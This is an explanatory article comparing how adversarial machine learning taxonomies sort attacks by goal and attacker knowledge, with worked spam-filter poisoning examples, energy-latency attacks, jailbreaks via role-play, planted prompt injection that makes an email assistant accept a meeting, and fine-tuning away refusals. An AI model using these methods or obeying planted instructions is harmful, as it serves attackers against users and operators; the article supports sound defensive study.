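# How adversarial machine learning taxonomies classify attacks: goal, knowledge, capability, lifecycle stage and the cases between categories

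## What a taxonomy of attacks is and how to judge one

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to defend those systems. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have described many such attacks, sometimes giving the same one several names. A taxonomy of attacks sorts them into named categories by stated criteria. The familiar model comes from biology, where every species has one place among the others. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, likewise define a taxonomy as letting one identify a thing uniquely. Attacks on computers have proved harder to classify uniquely than species.

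### Models, applications and attacks

Machine learning begins with training. In its most common form, an algorithm receives a set of examples labeled with the right answers, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and searches for the function that makes the fewest errors on them. Designers usually add a penalty for complicated functions, so that the result does more than memorize the examples. People then run the resulting function, called the trained model, on new inputs and act on its outputs. Some systems alternate between training and use. For example, a spam filter may periodically retrain on the mail that has arrived since its last training. This keeps the filter up to date with new kinds of spam, but it also lets anyone who can send an email contribute to the training data.

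Most learning methods assume that new inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples. An attacker with some control over either can make that assumption false. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) identify this as the core of the security problem.

A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model application wraps such a model in ordinary software. The company running the application usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. The software may also retrieve documents, such as web pages or a customer's emails, and add them to the model's input. It may connect the model to tools, which are functions the model can call to search, send messages or run code. The model receives instructions and documents as one run of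 text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A handful of attack names come up again and again:

- Evasion: altering an input to a finished model so that its output is wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.
- Poisoning: altering training data, or the model itself, so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.
- Backdoor: a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that a chosen trigger in the input sets off.
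- Model extraction: recovering a model's parameters, structure or function, usually by sending it queries and studying the answers.
- Membership inference: finding out whether a given record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Jailbreak: a prompt that makes a model produce output its developer has restricted.
- Prompt injection: text that a language model application wrongly follows as an instruction. It is direct when the user supplies it, and indirect when it comes through content that the system reads.

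Some of these names overlap. A backdoor is often the result of poisoning, and a user who types a direct prompt injection may also be attempting a jailbreak.

Security people also distinguish four words that people mix up in everyday speech. A threat is a possible source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, an attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit such a weakness, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose a shop takes orders by email and uses a filter that retrains on incoming mail. A rival who wants the shop to lose orders is a threat, and the filter's training on mail from strangers is a vulnerability. If the rival sends messages that train the filter to block orders, that is an attack. The risk depends on how likely the rival is to do this and how much the lost orders are worth.

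*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result". The system's owner decides what counts as unauthorized, so the same steps are not an attack when they are part of an approved security test. According to a footnote in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005), the literature does not use the terms "attacks", "vulnerabilities" and "flaws" consistently. A reader who compares two taxonomies should therefore first check which of these each one classifies.

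### What taxonomies are for

An axis is one criterion a taxonomy uses to sort attacks, such as what the attacker wants or whether the attacker can modify the training data. A taxonomy with several axes assigns each attack one category on each axis. The combination of categories is called a cell, as in a table.

One use of a taxonomy is to provide a shared vocabulary. Howard, at Sandia National Laboratories, and Longstaff, at the CERT Coordination Center (an American team that coordinates responses to internet security incidents), wanted one because organizations that collected incident reports each used their own terms, so nobody could combine or compare the results. Common categories also make it possible to count incidents. In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, Howard (1998) classified 4,299 incidents reported to CERT between 1989 and 1995, then worked out how often attackers used particular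 tools and weaknesses and what resulted.

Researchers also use taxonomies to look for gaps. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, sorted the attacks on malware detectors, spam filters and similar products, then listed kinds of attack that others had studied in image recognition but hardly anyone had tried in security. The other common use is threat modelling, which means describing what a given attacker wants, knows and can do. A designer can go through a taxonomy cell by cell to list attackers to consider.

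A taxonomy's axes determine what people can find with it. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that a taxonomy embodies a theory of the things it sorts, because it fixes which facts people record and which differences count. The machine learning schemes that follow mostly classify attacks from the attacker's perspective, as does the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other lists start from the assets at stake or the harms that result.

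### An early scheme for machine learning

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes for classifying attacks, which the same group refined in 2010. The group was thinking of classifiers used for security, such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors, where each input is either harmful or benign. The 2010 definitions are as follows.

Influence concerns the attacker's capability. A causative attack influences learning through control over training data. An exploratory attack does not affect training and exploits errors the trained classifier already makes.

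Security violation is the kind of damage an attack does. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the classifier as false negatives. An availability attack denies service, usually by causing false positives, in which the classifier blocks inputs it should let through.

Specificity concerns how narrow the attacker's aim is. A targeted attack focuses on one particular instance, an indiscriminate one on a wide class.

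Two categories on each of three axes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Barreno and colleagues filled all eight with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter so that one planned spam gets through | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks one expected message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter so that any one of many variants gets through | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks ordinary mail in general |
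| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Bury one chosen inbox in unwanted replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whatever spam will get past | Bury any of several inboxes in unwanted replies |

Spammers have long added words that are common in ordinary mail and rare in spam, so that the filter gives their messages a lower overall score. This is an exploratory integrity attack because it gets harmful mail in without changing the filter. It is targeted if the spammer wants to deliver one particular message and indiscriminate if any message will do.

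The dictionary attack belongs at the other corner of the grid because it is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. Barreno and colleagues tried it on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends emails that contain a large part of the dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam, raises the spam scores of the words in them, and soon stops ordinary mail. In inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the unattacked filter recognized 97% of legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the figure fell to 66% with an English dictionary and to 47% with a list of common words from Usenet discussion groups. An idealized version that contained every possible word reduced it to 4.6%. The remaining legitimate mail was classified as spam or "unsure".

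The focused attack is closely related and differs on only one axis. The attacker guesses the words of a single legitimate message that the victim is expecting and puts them in the attack emails. When the attacker guessed half of the words, again at 1% contamination, the filter classified the target message as legitimate only 5.8% of the time.

That difference mattered a good deal for defence. The researchers tested a countermeasure that trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on a small test set of known mail, and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably worse. It discarded every dictionary attack email, but only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. Barreno and colleagues think this is likely because a focused attack damages the handling of one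 future message, and that damage may not show up in the test set. These results cover one filter and one collection of email, with no attacker who adapts to the defence, but they are decent evidence that the specificity axis marks a difference defenders should care about.

The 2010 paper also ties the axes to a formal game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H. An exploratory attacker chooses a procedure that shapes E, the data on which the finished model f will run. A causative attacker chooses that procedure and a second one, which shapes X, the training data from which H produces f. The defender's loss is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over every pair (x, y) in E, where x is an input, y is its true label and C is the penalty for giving x the label f(x). Influence therefore determines which procedures the attacker can choose. The other two axes determine whether C is high on false negatives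 or false positives, and on a few inputs or many.

Some categories in the grid are weaker. For exploratory availability, Barreno and colleagues gave the example of a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounces, holiday notices and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. The filter makes no error, since the replies are not spam. The group conceded that attacks of this type on the learning component itself are uncommon. Because this attack can't sensibly be aimed at a particular message, they let "targeted" mean a particular inbox for this row. This makes their description of the three dimensions as independent look a little strained.

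The definition of an availability attack also changed. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined it as an attack that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable, and they called it a broader class than integrity attacks. By 2010 it was defined as denial of service, usually through false positives. If an attacker gets so much spam through a filter that the user gives up on it, the attack is an availability attack under the 2006 definition but seems to fit the integrity category better under the 2010 one.

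Membership inference has no place in the grid because it doesn't make the classifier commit either kind of error. The 2010 paper mentions, as a research direction, that an adversary might extract personal information from a learning system, but it adds no category for this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, added privacy as a third security violation and acknowledged that the 2006 scheme had not captured it. This brought the grid to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells.

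### Tests of a good classification

General computer security had been arguing about such problems for some time. Howard and Longstaff, who took their list from earlier work by Amoroso, wanted categories with six properties. They should be:

- mutually exclusive, so that no two categories overlap;
- exhaustive, so that together they cover every possibility;
- unambiguous, with definitions clear enough to leave no doubt about where a case goes;
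- repeatable, so that different people who classify the same case get the same result;
- accepted, meaning logical and intuitive enough to win general approval;
- useful, in that they give insight into the field.

Exclusivity, the requirement that categories not overlap, is the criterion people get wrong first. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2006) explains that sorting people into Mac users and Windows users is not a taxonomy, because one person can use both. Plain lists of attack names have the same problem. Howard and Longstaff pointed out that the lists of their day included both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does its damage when some condition comes true), although a virus may contain a logic bomb. "Backdoor" and "poisoning" overlap in the same way. Real attackers also combine methods, so even a list of completely separate methods would put most real attacks in several categories.

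Landwehr and colleagues dealt with part of this by using several axes. They documented 50 actual security flaws and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered and where in the system it was. Each flaw has three entries by design, so nobody has to decide whether its origin matters more than its location. The group claimed exclusive and exhaustive categories only "where feasible", and said this was often not possible at the finer levels. Two of the 50 flaws needed a secondary category on the "how" axis alone.

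Howard and Longstaff objected to the "other" categories in the taxonomy by Landwehr's group, which suggest that a list may be incomplete, and to the possibility that an actual attack could fall into several categories. The second objection is partly unfair, since Landwehr's group was sorting flaws, and one attack may exploit several flaws. Howard and Longstaff largely conceded this. They instead broke an attack into parts (a tool, a vulnerability, an action, a target and an unauthorized result) and let an incident contain many attacks. They also warned that even a satisfactory taxonomy will fall short on some of the six tests.

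Even when a taxonomy separates the parts, one flaw can fall into different classes depending on the point of view. *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, a later paper by Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, shows this with a flaw that the internet worm of 1988 exploited. A server program called fingerd read a name from another computer without checking its length, so an overlong name could overwrite memory and make the server run the sender's code. Bishop tried to place this flaw in the seven classes of a 1970s study of operating systems. From the server's point of view, it was a failure to validate a parameter completely. From the sending program's, it was a limit that someone could violate, and from the operating system's, it was inadequate authorization. The class also changed when he described the flaw more abstractly. Two later schemes had similar problems.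 Bishop argued that a flaw's class should not depend on the point of view, as it did in all three schemes.

Bishop's remedy was to give each class exactly one property, tested by a yes or no question. His scheme asks separately whether a coding fault contributes to a flaw and whether an environmental fault does, because both may contribute. A flaw may therefore belong to many classes, and Bishop considered this overlap desirable, unlike the unique identification in the 1996 definition. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which emergency teams use for their records, similarly notes that it is not exclusive and that one incident may need several classifications.

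A scheme with several axes is exclusive and exhaustive whenever each axis is, because an attack with exactly one category on each axis has exactly one cell in the grid. Barreno's influence axis comes close to being exclusive and exhaustive because it amounts to a yes-or-no question, in Bishop's sense, about whether the attacker influenced the training data. The answer is clear even for an attacker who poisons the training data and later crafts special inputs, since the causative game allows both moves.

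The security violation axis can approach exhaustiveness but not reach it, because the list of possible violations is open. Privacy, for example, was noticed later than integrity and availability. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each violation would remove the overlap between categories, though one attack could then get a yes to several questions. It would not reveal a violation that nobody has thought of.

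Repeatability is hardest to achieve on the specificity axis. Barreno and colleagues describe specificity as a spectrum, so any line between targeted and indiscriminate attacks is a convention. The classification also depends on what the attacker intended, and Bishop kept motives out of his classes because they are hard to establish. A spammer who must deliver one particular message and a spammer who will settle for any of a hundred variants can send exactly the same email. Two analysts working from the same written threat model will probably put the attack in the same cell, but two who have only the mail log may well disagree. A taxonomy of attackers still has to include intention, because the attacker's aim is much of what its users want to know.

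## Attacker goal: confidentiality, integrity and availability

Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning usually classify the attacker's goal by the property of the system that the attacker tries to violate. Three such properties come from computer security. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it, integrity means that the system and its data are correct, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. In a hospital's record system, a thief who copies patients' files violates confidentiality, someone who changes the blood group in a patient's file violates integrity, and a gang that encrypts the database for ransom violates availability.

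These cases are easy to tell apart because a stored record has one correct value, and a request to read it either succeeds or fails. A trained model makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. SpamBayes failed to recognize about 3% of legitimate mail before Barreno and colleagues attacked it. Integrity therefore can't mean that every output is right, and a taxonomy needs a rule for which wrong outputs violate it.

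### How the definitions changed for learned models

Huang and colleagues, like Barreno's group before them, defined the properties for classifiers that detect something harmful. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) wanted definitions that would also cover other kinds of model. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with Huang's paper, uses attacker goals as one of its axes. So does NIST's draft of the next edition, released for comment in November 2026.

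| | Huang and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Harmful inputs pass as normal (false negatives) | The attacker induces outputs or behaviour of their own choosing | The system misperforms against its intended objectives, and its output serves the attacker's |
| Availability | Errors of both kinds make the system effectively unusable | Users lose access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system | Other users or processes lose timely and reliable access |
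| Secrets | The attacker obtains information that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users | The attacker exposes the model's structure or parameters, or its training data | Restricted or proprietary information leaks, including training data, weights and architecture |

Huang's definition of integrity needs a harmful class of inputs. Spam and network intrusions fit it, but traffic signs don't, so an attacker who makes a model mistake one sign for another causes neither a false negative nor a false positive in the sense Huang's group meant. Papernot and colleagues can call this an integrity attack because the attacker chose the output. They also count false positives in face recognition as integrity violations. A positive there means that the face matches, so a false positive lets an impostor in, whereas in a spam filter it blocks wanted mail.

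The definition of availability is less settled. Barreno's group changed theirs between 2006 and 2010, and Huang and colleagues use both versions on the same page. Papernot and colleagues called availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". A model is a function, so it always returns an output. Whether anyone can get that output, and how soon, depends on the servers and software around the model.

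### Integrity and availability

NIST's definition of an availability breakdown describes an outage, in which people can't reach a system or can't rely on it to respond in time. But NIST also classifies poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy as an availability attack, even though the poisoned model may respond as promptly as before. NIST reasons that people effectively can't use a model that performs badly on everything.

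Papernot and colleagues discuss the same kind of attack under integrity. They cite, for example, Biggio and colleagues, who degraded a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) by flipping about 40% of its training labels at random, or about 30% when they started with the examples the model classified most confidently. NIST describes label flipping as a way to attack availability.

Attacks that poison detectors are harder to classify by goal. Industrial plants use detectors that learn what normal sensor readings look like, and operators often retrain them as the plant's behaviour drifts. An attacker can feed in signals that imitate corrupted sensors during training, so that the detector later misses a real attack. NIST lists this as availability poisoning. Huang and colleagues studied a similar attack on a detector that internet providers could use to notice sudden floods of traffic.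 Their attacker sent extra traffic along one route during training, so that the detector treated large variations there as normal and missed a later flood. Huang's group, however, called this an integrity attack, because its purpose was to increase false negatives. The flood itself is a denial of service, so the attacker violates the integrity of the detector in order to violate the availability of the network. Anyone who records an attack's goal therefore has to say which system it refers to.

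NIST classifies the goal of a poisoning attack mostly by how broad the damage is. Attacks that degrade the model on all inputs are availability attacks, and attacks that change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs are integrity attacks. Barreno and colleagues treated breadth as a separate axis, specificity, so some attacks fall into different categories in the two taxonomies. For example, Barreno's group classified the focused attack on SpamBayes, which makes the filter block one expected message, as a targeted availability attack, but under NIST's rule it is an integrity attack.

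The rule is useful in practice because, as NIST points out, a large drop in accuracy usually shows up in the performance figures developers already monitor, while targeted poisoning is very hard to defend against. But the poisoned plant detector fits the rule badly, since it may work normally except on the attacks it has learned to ignore.

Huang's definition, in which errors become an availability problem once the system is unusable, needs a threshold. Suppose someone receives 100 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages a day. The numbers here are invented. Let b be the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks, m the share of spam that it misses, and r the number of spam messages the person would rather read than lose one legitimate message. If reading one spam message costs one unit, a day with the filter costs 100m + 100br, and a day without it costs 100. The person is better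 off without the filter when

b > (1 − m) / r.

If the filter misses 5% of spam, the daily costs for three people are as follows.

| Person | r | Cost at b = 1% | Cost at b = 5% | Cost at b = 34% | Gives up the filter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 2 | 7 | 15 | 73 | b = 47.5% |
| Office worker | 20 | 25 | 105 | 685 | b = 4.75% |
| Shop that takes orders by email | 100 | 105 | 505 | 3,405 | b = 0.95% |

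An attack that raises b from 1% to 5% makes the filter useless to the office worker. The casual user loses a few messages but keeps the filter, and the shop should have switched it off even before the attack. The 34% column roughly matches the effect of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes with an English dictionary, if mail marked "unsure" counts as lost. Even at that rate, the casual user is better off with the filter.

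Missed spam can also make the filter useless, though only at a higher rate. At b = 1%, the office worker should keep the filter until it misses 80% of spam. An attacker who raises the miss rate from 5% to 60% damages the filter's integrity but leaves it worth using. Raising the rate to 90% makes the filter unusable.

The victim sets the threshold, through r, and the attacker may not know it. A company that runs the filter for thousands of people could set one figure in a service contract, but some customers would stop using the filter before it reached that figure. Two analysts could agree on every number in the mail log and still put the attack in different categories. Howard and Longstaff wanted classifications to be repeatable, and this one is repeatable only if someone writes down the threshold first.

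One could instead ask whether the attacker needs a particular output, which is close to Papernot's definition of integrity. A loan applicant who tricks a bank's model into approving her gains nothing if the bank switches the model off, so her attack is on integrity. A rival who wants the bank to lose business would benefit from the switch-off, so his attack is on availability. This test works reasonably well for models that make decisions people want, but badly for filters, because a filter that is off lets everything through. Huang and colleagues observed that a user whose filter blocks too much legitimate mail is likely to disable it and then see the spammer's advertisements. A spammer can therefore get past a filter by destroying its availability.

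### Attacks that leave the answers correct

Energy-latency attacks make a model slower or more expensive to run. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with sponge examples, inputs crafted to use as much energy or time as possible. These attacks are possible for two reasons. First, many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero, and specialized chips save work by skipping them. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving, as *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, explains. Second, inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation, according to a passage from Shumailov's paper quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020).

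*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarizes the work as leaving the predicted class unchanged. Shumailov's group increased energy use and delay about 30 times on language models whose inner workings they could see. On a commercial translation service that they could only query, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

NIST classes attacks that make a model do extra work as availability attacks, which is sound when the extra work causes delay. Someone who waits several seconds for a translation that normally takes a millisecond has lost timely access, even though the translation is right. Papernot and colleagues had already included speed in their account of availability. It is less clear whether an increase in the operator's bill counts as a loss of availability. An operator can often hide the extra work from users by adding machines,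 which costs money but preserves everyone's access.

Reasoning models are an obvious target for attacks that raise operating costs, because they write out intermediate steps before answering and their operators usually pay for that text. Suppose a company answers 10,000 customer questions a day and pays one cent for the reasoning behind each answer. An attacker plants text in the documents its model reads, which makes the model reason 30 times as long on every question. The company's daily bill for reasoning rises from $100 to $3,000, though customers still get correct answers. NIST's availability category includes a related attack, in which a short planted instruction makes a model do a time-consuming task before it replies.

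In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define availability as maintaining service quality under, among other things, "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's costs. This classification makes sense because an operator who can't pay will eventually limit or close the service. It still helps to record whether users lose time or the operator loses money, because a limit on spending per user protects the operator's budget but may cut off the users whom availability is supposed to protect.

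Energy-latency attacks can also start in training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls only a few model updates during training can make the model use more energy on every later input. This can cancel almost all the energy savings from specialized chips. NIST's definition of availability breakdown mentions energy-latency attacks only "via query access", so sponge poisoning has the same goal but requires a different capability, control over some training updates.

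NIST says that developers can usually detect availability poisoning from accuracy and similar metrics, but a sponge-poisoned model loses so little accuracy that *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) calls the drop unnoticeable. A developer who takes "availability" to mean accuracy would therefore monitor the wrong metrics. Cinà and colleagues examined ways to clean a poisoned model and concluded that these methods may be too expensive for most users.

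### Confidentiality and privacy

In ordinary security, stealing a company's design documents and stealing its customers' addresses are both breaches of confidentiality. For machine learning, NIST calls the corresponding category "privacy compromise". It says it chose the term because researchers in the field have tended to use "privacy" both for attacks that extract a model's weights or architecture and for those that expose its training data. Within this category, NIST distinguishes model privacy attacks from data privacy attacks.

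The field has a technical reason to prefer the word "privacy" to "confidentiality". Cryptographic methods can keep data secret while a model trains on it, which protects confidentiality in the usual sense, but the finished model may still reveal something about that data to anyone who queries it. Access controls on the database don't prevent this, because the attacker never accesses the database.

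Papernot and colleagues added privacy as a fourth property but grouped it with confidentiality because the attacks are so similar. In both, the attacker studies a model's behaviour to recover something the model contains. A single category may be enough for a researcher who wants to identify suspicious query patterns.

Grouping these attacks under confidentiality is less useful for deciding how to respond to them, because they can harm different people. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records and sells access to the model. A competitor who reconstructs the model by sending enough queries has taken the hospital's property, but may not have harmed any patient. Someone who uses membership inference may learn that a neighbour was in a dataset of people treated for addiction.

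The hospital can change its prices or sue the competitor, but it can't make the neighbour's treatment secret again, and the neighbour may never have used or heard of the model. The defences also differ. Differential privacy adds noise in training so that no single record has much influence on the model, and NIST recommends it against membership inference and training data reconstruction. It doesn't guarantee that the model as a whole will be hard to copy. NIST mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against copying, but warns that determined attackers can get round both.

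One interest can also be at stake without the other. If the hospital publishes the weights, nobody can steal them any more, but the patients are at greater risk because anyone can now examine the model. The owner of a weather model may have a great deal to lose from theft, but the training data includes no patients.

Language model applications have added a third kind of secret, stored outside the model. NIST's taxonomy for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images) extends the heading to information that a system can look up, such as a user's emails, and to the extraction of system prompts, which companies may regard as commercial secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that anyone who tests for privacy must say where the data is, since a defence against memorization in the weights doesn't stop a search tool from returning documents the user shouldn't see. They list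 confidentiality and privacy as separate objectives, but their definitions overlap because confidentiality includes disclosure of training data and privacy includes the memorization that makes this disclosure possible.

A better rule would be to record whose secret an attack targets and where that secret is kept. When one privacy category covers both the people in the training data and the model owner's trade secrets, it is easy to overlook those people, who need the category most.

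### Misuse enablement

NIST has separate taxonomies for predictive AI, whose outputs are labels or numbers, and for generative AI. Only the generative one has a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The usual example is a jailbreak. Take a chatbot whose developer has trained it to refuse to write fraudulent letters, and a paying customer who gets one by asking it to play a character in a story. The argument for a separate goal runs like this:

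1. The customer is entitled to use the chatbot and only types messages into it, as any customer does.
2. The letter contains no secret. The chatbot writes it from general knowledge of how people write letters.
3. Every other customer gets the usual service.
4. The chatbot works. It received a request and produced a competent letter in reply.
5. The developer had nevertheless forbidden this use and taken technical steps to prevent it, and the customer defeated them.

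Confidentiality, availability and integrity are then all intact, and the attack must have violated something else.

The fourth premise is the weak one. If "works" means that the chatbot does what its developer intended, a jailbroken chatbot has failed, because the developer intended it to refuse. This fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation, in which the system misperforms against its intended objectives and produces output that serves the attacker's. It also fits Barreno's spam filter example, because a chatbot that refuses some requests is partly a filter for requests, and a successful jailbreak is a false negative.

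NIST's lists give some support to this reply. The index puts "misaligned outputs" under integrity violations, and the discussion of indirect prompt injection lists jailbreaking as a technique for integrity attacks. Jailbreaking can therefore count as an integrity attack when a stranger uses it against a customer and as misuse when the customer uses it.

This difference is a fairly good reason to keep the goals separate. When a stranger's planted text makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent shop, the customer is the victim and can't trust the answer. In the fraudulent letter case, the customer gets what they asked for and someone outside the system is harmed. A developer can respond to the letter case by monitoring accounts and banning customers, but that would make no sense when the customer is the victim.

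Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) makes it harder to argue that misuse is an integrity violation. When developers publish a model's weights, a person can download a copy and train it a little more until it stops refusing requests. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and counts it among the misuse attacks. The developer's own copy still refuses, and the altered copy does what the person running it intends. Calling this an integrity violation assumes that the developer's intentions still define correct behaviour for a copy on somebody else's computer. A licence may say that they do, but this sense of integrity is very different from the one that applies to a hospital record.

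Whether a request falls in this category depends on what the model's owner has restricted. If two companies offer the same model and only one of them blocks fraudulent letters, the same request is an attack on one service and ordinary use of the other. Howard and Longstaff's earlier definition of an attack also let the owner decide what is unauthorized. A list of misuse attacks is a poor guide to harm, since a model with no restrictions will have no entries on it. NIST presents the category's generality as an advantage, because methods for breaking restrictions are often the same whatever the restriction prevents, and researchers can classify them without agreeing on which uses are harmful.

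### Proposals for more goals

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list eight security objectives for language model systems. Five come in addition to the classic three:

- Safety: preventing harmful instructions, dangerous recommendations, policy bypass and unsafe execution.
- Privacy: reducing memorization, membership inference and leaks between users.
- Fairness: avoiding disproportionate errors, stereotyping and similar treatment of users.
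- Accountability: making it possible to audit and reverse actions, and to assign responsibility for them.
- Agency control: keeping a model that acts in the world within the user's intent, its tool permissions and the organization's policy.

A jailbreak fits here as a violation of safety. Agency control is the most interesting addition because it concerns authority. Suppose an assistant may read its user's email and manage the calendar, and the user asks for a summary of the day's messages. One message contains planted text that makes the assistant accept a meeting. The calendar entry is accurate, no secret has leaked and everything still runs, but the user never asked for the meeting. NIST would call this an integrity attack, since it puts the hijacking of agents (language model systems that act through tools) in that category. The label is correct, but it doesn't distinguish an assistant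 that gives a wrong summary from one that takes an unauthorized action. The two need different fixes, since limiting what the assistant may do without asking would prevent the unauthorized action but not the wrong summary.

Accountability seems to add less as an attacker goal. An attacker who deletes the record of what an assistant did damages accountability, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also include logs in their definition of integrity. Attackers seldom target fairness. It is on the list because their survey also covers weaknesses that people can trigger by accident. A list of what a defender should protect can reasonably be longer than a list of what attackers want.

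Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define integrity. If integrity means that the system does what it should, then misuse, unsafe actions and unfair treatment all violate it. Strictly, an outage does too, because the system should have answered. A narrower definition leaves room for more goals, but more attacks will then violate several of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept this overlap and don't treat attack names as mutually exclusive. For a defender, the longer list is probably worth the overlap where an added goal needs a different defence, as misuse and agency control do.

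NIST is considering revising its incident-response guidance to include one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that go beyond the task their operator set during training or testing. Some of these incidents have no attacker, so they can't be classified by attacker goal.

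## Attacker knowledge: white-box, gray-box and black-box

Taxonomies usually classify attackers as white-box, gray-box or black-box, according to how much they know about the inner workings of the system they are attacking. Attackers with the same goal can differ widely in this knowledge. For example, a spammer who has a copy of the filter can test a message on it repeatedly before sending it, while one who has never seen the filter has to guess.

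NIST defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its training data, architecture (how the parts of the model connect) and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system. They may be able to query the model, but they know nothing else about how its developers trained it. A gray-box attacker has knowledge between these two levels. They might know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or the model and its parameters but not the training data.

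NIST doesn't apply these definitions consistently. Its chapter on evasion describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and leaves out the training data. Someone who downloads a published model without its training data is therefore a gray-box attacker under the general definition and a white-box attacker in the evasion chapter. The definition of full knowledge has to depend on the attacker's goal. Leaving out the training data hardly matters for evasion, because the attacker only has to fool the finished model. The general definition makes no sense for membership inference, because an attacker who has the training data already knows which records are in it.

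### Knowledge as a list of four components

Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, give the three labels a formal version. They write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list with four entries:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data. X is the set of features, the properties of an input that the model takes into account. f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimizes in training, and w stands for the trained parameters and hyperparameters. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate of that component. Biggio and Roli name four combinations:

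| Case | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | Estimated | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | Estimated | Known | Estimated | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |

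In a spam filter, D is the mail it trained on, X the words it counts, f the method that turns the counts into scores, and w the resulting score for each word. SpamBayes is open-source, so any spammer can know X and f, but D and w differ between inboxes. In the surrogate data case, a spammer collects similar mail, trains a private copy of SpamBayes on it, and uses the copy's word scores to estimate the victim's. In the surrogate learner case, a spammer who doesn't know which filter the victim uses trains a substitute and hopes that whatever gets past it also gets past the victim's filter. The second case involves much more guessing, but NIST would call both spammers gray-box.

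The "zero knowledge" row contains estimates because, as Biggio and Roli point out, nobody attacks a system in complete ignorance. An attacker who knows that a model tells animals apart also knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker must know at least what kind of features the model uses. For example, if a malware detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, adding code that never runs won't change the result.

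Four components with two states each allow 16 combinations. One that Biggio and Roli don't name has become common, in which people who download a published model know its features, architecture and parameters but can only estimate its training data. The components also aren't independent, since an attacker with enough money and the exact data, features and algorithm could repeat the training and get a similar model.

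The tuple covers only knowledge of the system, but some attacks depend on knowing other things. An attacker who knew everything about SpamBayes could still fail at the focused attack because they knew too little about the victim's mail.

### Listing what is secret

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers use "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, often giving one word several meanings. They decline to redefine the words yet again. Instead, they list what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

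- the model's architecture and its weights, which are most of a neural network's parameters;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness the system uses when it runs, where the attacker may know the actual values or only the distribution they come from;
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can send queries, and whether the replies contain detailed scores or only the top label.

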